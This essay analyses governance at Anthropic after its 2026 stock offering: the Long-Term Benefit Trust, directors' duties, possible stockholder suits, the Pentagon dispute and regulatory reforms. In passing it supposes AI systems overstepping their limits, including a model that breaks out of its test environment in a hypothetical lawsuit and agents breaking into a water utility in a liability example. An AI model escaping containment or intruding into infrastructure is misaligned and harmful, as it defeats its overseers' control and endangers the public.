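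According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, but their Class N shares don't let them vote for directors. Both companies can still sue as stockholders. They also sell Anthropic computing power under contracts that may give them more influence than a vote would.

### Choosing directors and directing them

The Trust elected Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board. He owes the same duties as Dario Amodei, to the same company and stockholders.

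If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could urge the four Class T directors to vote against releasing it. The directors should listen, because the trustees' reasons may bear on the public's interests, but must reach their own decision. Directors who voted no just because the trustees urged them to, without looking at the test results, might not count as "informed" and could lose the protection of section 365(b). If the directors studied the results and voted to release the model, the trustees could replace them, though perhaps not before the release.

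In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it expects the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, such as whether its leaders have good reasons to test models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market. It never meant the Trust to review each product. The charter has long entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). One of these is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

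A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. On loops's reading of the pre-offering charter, the Trust would have to block such decisions through the directors it had elected.

The Trust's right to fill four of the seven board seats also does not guarantee it a majority. In early October one of its seats was vacant, so the board had three Trust directors and three others, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. Zinner reports that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever can withhold that approval can stop the Trust from filling a majority of the board with its first choices.

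The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both. A stockholder could hardly claim that the board had made no attempt to monitor AI risk. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee depends on what Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators tell it.

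Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the Trust's power over the board, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Zinner writes that the trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. This gives a founder the chance to object to someone whose job would include checking the founders, though not to veto the appointment.

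### What the trustees owe

In an ordinary trust, someone holds property for the benefit of particular people. If a bank holds $1 million in trust for a child and invests it carelessly, the child can sue the bank. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of particular people. Courts were traditionally wary of non-charitable purpose trusts because nobody had an obvious right to enforce them. Delaware allows them, and the document that creates the trust can name someone to enforce it.

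Anthropic organized its trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law, with the same purpose as the company, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must use their powers loyally and carefully for that purpose. A trustee who sold a board nomination would plainly breach this duty. It would be much harder to show that trustees breached it by electing directors who were too keen on fast releases, because the company's purpose includes both developing advanced AI and doing so responsibly.

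Few people could bring such a case. Lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. But the trustees choose most of the board, which would decide whether the company sues them, and large stockholders may prefer trustees who are lenient about safety. Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement. An attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, but a trust meant to help a company balance its mission with investors' returns may not qualify as one.

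Stockholders might instead argue that the Trust is a controlling stockholder, since it can elect most of the board, and therefore owes them duties directly. Even then, they would probably need evidence of disloyalty, because under section 144 controlling stockholders are no longer liable for damages for carelessness.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. In late October the Trust had four members and one vacancy:

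- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

After reading the registration statement closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described the Trust in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The members' careers support that description. The trustees' main task is to choose and judge directors, which does not take technical expertise. But if the company's managers and directors all underestimated a danger, the trustees might not notice.

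### Who can overrule the Trust?

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the Trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic considered the arrangement an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Critics worried that big investors could combine to dismantle the Trust if it cost them money.

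The failsafe was hard to assess from outside. According to loops, the charter in force shortly before the offering let stockholders convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed. From this, loops inferred that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A separate voting agreement, which loops thought might restrict whom the Trust could elect, was not public then either.

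Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters, which on this reading include overruling the Trust.

This arrangement removes much of the danger from outside investors, because Amazon and Google have no general vote and the public's shares cannot outvote the founders. But it also lets the people whom the Trust is supposed to check act together against it. If the trustees installed directors who wanted to delay a very profitable model, the founders and staff might have a lot of money at stake in overruling them. Even after giving away 80% of their shares, the founders would each have about $4 billion of stock at the offer price. However, many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they may be harder than investors to persuade to support a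 reckless plan.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone who is not bound by its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Those provisions require directors to balance profit against that purpose, so the new holder could lawfully elect directors who gave profit much more weight.

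The founders and the Trust check each other on whether Anthropic gives up its public benefit status. The founders can deliver or block the stockholder vote that the change would need, but a board on which the Trust had filled its four seats could refuse to propose it.

### What going public changed

Anthropic's registration took effect on November 18, and trading was due to begin the next day, according to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The offering closed on November 20 with the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares, according to Anthropic's closing announcement.

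Since the listing, stockholders can own far less stock and still qualify to sue over the balancing requirement. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so section 367 would have required stockholders to own $19.3 billion of stock, compared with $2 million now.

Federal securities law also gives the buyers a claim unrelated to balancing. If a registration statement contains a materially false or misleading statement, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company and its directors without proving intent to deceive. The directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. Exculpation does not apply, because it covers only fiduciary duties under state law. Any damages go to investors, not to Anthropic.

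If the truth about such a statement came out and halved the share price to $41.50, buyers of all 1.127 billion shares would together lose about $47 billion.

Investors might sue under securities law after an AI disaster. Mowshowitz thinks the registration statement plays down both the dangers of the technology and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. But investors would need to identify a specific misleading statement, and Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law pushes directors to disclose serious risks, but it does not stop them from taking those risks.

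Anthropic's directors can now see every day what investors think of their decisions. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public benefit status. There was little sign of this in November. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but raised that to 980 million at $83, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. The stock closed at $88.91 on November 20. Nobody can know whether it would have closed higher if Anthropic were a conventional company.

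The share price also makes caution look more expensive. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the offering, a delay that knocked 5% off the share price would cost stockholders $75 billion on paper. The directors may accept that cost for the public's sake, but investors and employees will be able to calculate their own losses.

### Two suits against the same board

An investment fund that owns $5 million of Class A stock might think Anthropic spends too much on its mission. Its most obvious target would be the company's Public Benefit Fund, which may make large donations or help workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), subject to stockholder approval. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board can add another 2% each time Anthropic's value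 rises by half above a set baseline.

An investor who bought in the offering could not bring a derivative suit over the original commitment, which Anthropic made a month earlier. The investor would have to challenge a later addition. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion, the company's value reaches $2.25 trillion and the board adds 2% of the shares, worth $45 billion. The investor asks the court for an injunction, arguing that the directors have ignored stockholders' interests.

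At a conventional company this would be a strong complaint, since Delaware courts expect charitable gifts to be reasonable in size. Anthropic's directors would answer with minutes showing they had discussed the cost to stockholders and what the money might achieve. If none of them had a personal interest in the gift, section 365(b) would probably defeat the claim. The investor would have a stronger case if a director ran one of the charities due to receive the money.

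A second investor, with $3 million of stock, thinks the same board is reckless. Anthropic has found in testing that a new model sometimes breaks out of its test environment. The safety team wants three more months to work on the problem, but a competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the directors approve its release in three weeks. The investor inspects the minutes and sues, arguing that the board gave almost no weight to the public.

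The directors would reply that their safety committee had studied the results and recommended extra safeguards. They could add that Anthropic's mission requires it to stay competitive. Mowshowitz reports that the company has already told investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. A judge might find this reasoning self-serving but would be unlikely to call the decision irrational, so the second investor's suit would probably also fail under section 365(b). Even if the investor won, the ruling might come too late, because an injunction cannot undo harm the model has already done.

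The second investor's best hope would be California's SB 53. Suppose Anthropic had promised the three months of work in its published safety framework, and the directors knew that when they approved the earlier date. They would then have knowingly let the company break state law, and section 365(b) would not protect them. They could have to repay any money the release cost Anthropic.

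## Do the duties hold when investors, staff or governments push back?

Anthropic's directors can lawfully choose either caution or speed, and OpenAI's have similar freedom on most commercial questions. Their choices depend partly on pressure from investors who can withhold money, suppliers who can withhold computing power, staff who can leave, and governments. Most scholars who have studied these companies expect directors to give in and do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, warn that directors may also do too much for the mission, harming both it and the investors.

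### Why directors may do too little

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. Suppose a company could raise its share price from $100 to $110 by polluting a river, and a bidder who plans to do so offers $110 a share. An investor with 100 shares would make $1,000 by selling. The investor might happily give up $1,000 to save the river, but refusing to sell 100 shares will almost certainly not stop the bid. If most investors reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect such a bid may pollute the river themselves to keep control.

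Hart and Zingales add that directors drift because they wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize stockholder value. At a conventional Delaware company, the courts would largely agree with that belief. Founders can resist drift by writing commitments into the charter, keeping extra voting power or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of this approach.

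*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies protected themselves against the wrong people. Ordinary employees usually want a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. But AI researchers with valuable stock gain a lot if a gamble succeeds and can easily find other work if it fails. The chapter calls such employees, and suppliers who own stock, "superstakeholders". A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop without Microsoft's servers.

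The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, when staff and Microsoft forced the board to reinstate him. Its account of what happened is admittedly speculative. Employees had money at stake, but many may simply have thought the board was wrong.

The chapter also considers two private remedies. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals, but these awards usually cover about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Or it could pay staff in cash, raised by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission. Few investors would buy such bonds on the scale that AI development requires.

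### How investors can move a well-meaning board

In 2023 the law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that OpenAI's need for large cash investments would defeat clever governance. Fried and Reiter quote his line that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* how this can happen even if directors care only about the public. Venture capital firms provide money in stages, so they can refuse the next round. Cloud companies can threaten to withhold computing power, and a founder can threaten to leave.

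In Weiss's example, a startup can add a safety feature that raises its product's value to society by 10 units but makes the product less profitable. Its investor threatens to cut off funding unless the startup releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing that funding would close the company.

| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What public-minded directors do under pressure | Society's loss from the pressure |
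| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | Refuse to release it, as they would have done anyway | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release it without the feature | 10 |

The directors in the last row give in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product. Only directors who would rather lose the company than accept any avoidable risk could ignore the threat, and society would lose the product if they did.

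Weiss also doubts that independent directors always judge risk better than founders. These directors have less reason to put profit first, but they know less about the technology. They might approve something dangerous, or block something safe because they distrust the founder who vouches for it.

This kind of pressure depends on how much the company needs a particular backer. Anthropic sold about $94 billion of stock in November 2026, mostly to investors who have no further funding to withhold, but it still buys computing power from Amazon and Google and still has competitors. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, which had previously paused work on models it considered dangerous, would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter cite this as an effect of competition. A pause that only lets a less careful company take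 the lead may not make anyone safer, so although the change looks like drift, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the directors changed their judgment or gave up a principle.

### Why directors may do too much

Fried and Reiter base their warning mainly on the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it an 11-seat board, with nine seats for independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

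For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes privately. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. In 2021 the board decided that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in the West Bank. Israeli law did not allow Avi Zinger, who held the license for Israel, to refuse sales in the West Bank while selling in Israel. That July, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

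Unilever had objected, but it bore most of the consequences. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger, whose license was about to expire when the directors tried to end it, sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him the permanent right to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand.

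Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever twice. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

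Fried and Reiter call directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians" and think they are dangerous because investors cannot remove them and nobody can reward them for success, since a social mission has no agreed measure like profit. A guardian can therefore pursue a personal cause or badly misjudge what the board can achieve. They see the same result at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, Altman returned anyway, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies.

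### How strong is the evidence?

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission may sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both had a crisis, though Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before an open one. Weiss considers OpenAI and Anthropic too small a sample to generalize from.

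The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. The company's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week. The news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the article.

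Ben & Jerry's directors may also have failed more because they lacked power than because they were independent. Unilever could give Zinger what he wanted because it controlled most of the company's assets and decisions. If the directors could have vetoed the sale of the Israeli business, they might have achieved their aim, though at a greater cost to investors.

OpenAI's crisis supports both predictions. *Amoral Drift* treats it as a case of staff and a supplier overriding the mission, while Fried and Reiter treat it as a case of directors overreaching. Both descriptions fit because the directors acted boldly and then found they had little support, so the episode is weak evidence about which problem is more common.

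Some companies controlled by charities have done well for decades, but those charities depend on profit to carry out their missions. The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company uses its income to support a school, so it wants the company to make money. Fried and Reiter argue that Hershey's success should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the OpenAI Foundation may have to sacrifice profit to serve its mission. The foundation's large stake in OpenAI does give it some of the same interest in profit. Partly for that reason, Fried and Reiter expect its current directors to avoid another crisis in the short run, but they think the risk will grow as new directors take over.

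The two predictions are compatible, since a board could defer to investors for years and then do something drastic. Delaware's benefit corporation statute would usually protect the directors in both cases.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government put pressure on Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop its demand, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk reported. The label restricts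 the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The ban could have cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government argued that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine the military's classified systems.

The courts disagreed, partly because the department had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rejected one and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to TechSpot, Lin also said that the government's continued use of Claude undercut its national security claim. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation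 made on the other ground, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract. Goldblatt writes that it "did not visibly resist" the government's demands, even though it has the industry's most elaborate structure for protecting its mission. Anthropic had weaker structural protections but a leader willing to risk the business. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction rather than the corporate form.

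Anthropic clearly did not do too little in this dispute, but it is harder to say whether it did too much. The Pentagon can use other companies' models, so the refusal may not have prevented the uses Anthropic objected to. People also disagree about whether a company or an elected government should decide how the military uses a lawful product. But investors do not seem to have suffered, since they valued Anthropic at $380 billion in mid-February and $965 billion in May.

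Goldblatt's conclusion is open to challenge because corporate form helps determine which leaders keep their jobs. According to Fried and Reiter, the preferred stockholders, mainly outside investors, elected only one of Anthropic's seven directors in April 2026. If investors had chosen the board, it might have replaced a chief executive who risked billions of dollars over two contract terms, or the chief executive might have given in to keep the job. Benefit corporation law also let Anthropic's directors support the refusal to protect people who might be put under surveillance, without having to claim that it would be profitable.

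This objection shows that Anthropic's legal form may have helped its leaders hold out. But OpenAI's directors had at least as much legal protection, so such protection alone does not make leaders resist. The companies also differed in ways unrelated to their leaders' convictions, such as commercial position, and OpenAI may have negotiated privately. Conviction is not a dependable safeguard either, since Anthropic's leaders relaxed their policy on pausing dangerous work in the same month they defied the Pentagon.

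No board could have resisted every form of government pressure. If Congress passed a valid law requiring AI companies to supply the military without restrictions, directors who knowingly disobeyed it would breach their duty of loyalty, regardless of the mission in their charter.

### A mission-only rule for every frontier developer

The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain, including a clause that requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Congress could impose a similar rule on every company that develops the most powerful models.

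The rule would stop directors from accepting a danger to the public because stockholders would profit. Fried and Reiter point out that companies without guardians will rush to take up any profitable project that a guarded company abandons. Applying the rule to the whole industry would also reduce this problem. Meta's directors, for example, could no longer justify releasing a dangerous model by arguing that it would be good for Meta.

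Investors might demand a larger share of the company in return for their money, or invest elsewhere. Weiss thinks that famous companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money on unusual terms but that a typical startup cannot. A rule limited to the largest developers would avoid much of this problem. But investors could still threaten to withhold funds, and directors could still describe a fast release as good for the mission. The rule would also give more boards the kind of open-ended power that worries Fried and Reiter.

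### Letting outsiders or a public official sue

The law could let people whom an AI system might injure enforce a developer's public duties. This would fill the most obvious gap in benefit corporation law, but the right to sue would achieve little under the existing standard. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that holds Patagonia's nonvoting stock, told Latsonas that the benefit corporation form lets boards invoke several competing aims and escape real scrutiny. A hospital patient who sued an AI developer's directors would lose under section 365(b) for the same reasons a stockholder would. The reform would therefore also need a stricter duty, such as the mission-only rule.

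Giving everyone affected the right to sue could also lead to lawsuits over every major release, some brought by competitors or political campaigners. A public official could choose cases more carefully and would not need to own stock. Dorff and Whitmer argued in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* that the attorneys general had to keep OpenAI's mission enforceable. Tallarita has pointed out that these officials are too busy and understaffed to police charities properly, so the work would probably need a specialist office with its own budget and the right to inspect board records.

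Such an official could address both predicted failures, by challenging a reckless release and by asking a court to remove directors who were using the company for a personal cause. But the Pentagon dispute shows the danger of this reform, because an official who can sue an AI company for neglecting the public can also threaten to do so when the company offends the government.

### Personal accountability for executives

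Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after few executives had been penalised over the financial crisis. Regulators must approve people for the most senior jobs, and each person has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove bad faith.

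In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system. When TSB moved its customers to the system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts.

The law could similarly require an AI developer to name the executive responsible for keeping dangerous tests isolated. In the earlier example of agents breaking into a water utility, a regulator could punish that executive for carelessness without showing that the company had lost money, and exculpation would not apply. This would fix the weakness of the duty of care and make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else had checked.

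The regime would need detailed safety rules and a regulator that understood the technology. It might also discourage capable people from taking safety jobs, or encourage them to collect paperwork that proves they were careful. A fine the size of Abarca's would not deter a founder with $20 billion of stock, though a ban from the industry might. The regime also would not change the company's goals, so an executive who took every reasonable step could still be working for a board that accepted too much risk.

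### Liability and licensing

Lawmakers could leave directors' duties alone and make AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Directors who care only about stockholders would then have a financial reason to protect the public. The main limit on this approach is the company's wealth. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer could pay for only $200 billion of the $1 trillion in harm. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover the remaining $800 billion.

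Licensing would require developers to get permission before training or releasing certain models. Neither investors nor self-appointed directors would then have the final say on how much danger the public should accept, which would address both predicted failures. If a company broke the licensing rules, stockholders could also cite that as a clear violation in an oversight claim.

Licensing would slow access to useful products, and the cost of compliance could keep smaller competitors out. Licensing would also give the government more power over companies it may want to punish or favor. The government already has some of that power. According to TechSpot, Anthropic reached an agreement with the administration in June 2026 that let it release two models after a shutdown over security concerns. A licensing law with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal could restrain officials more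 than private negotiations do.
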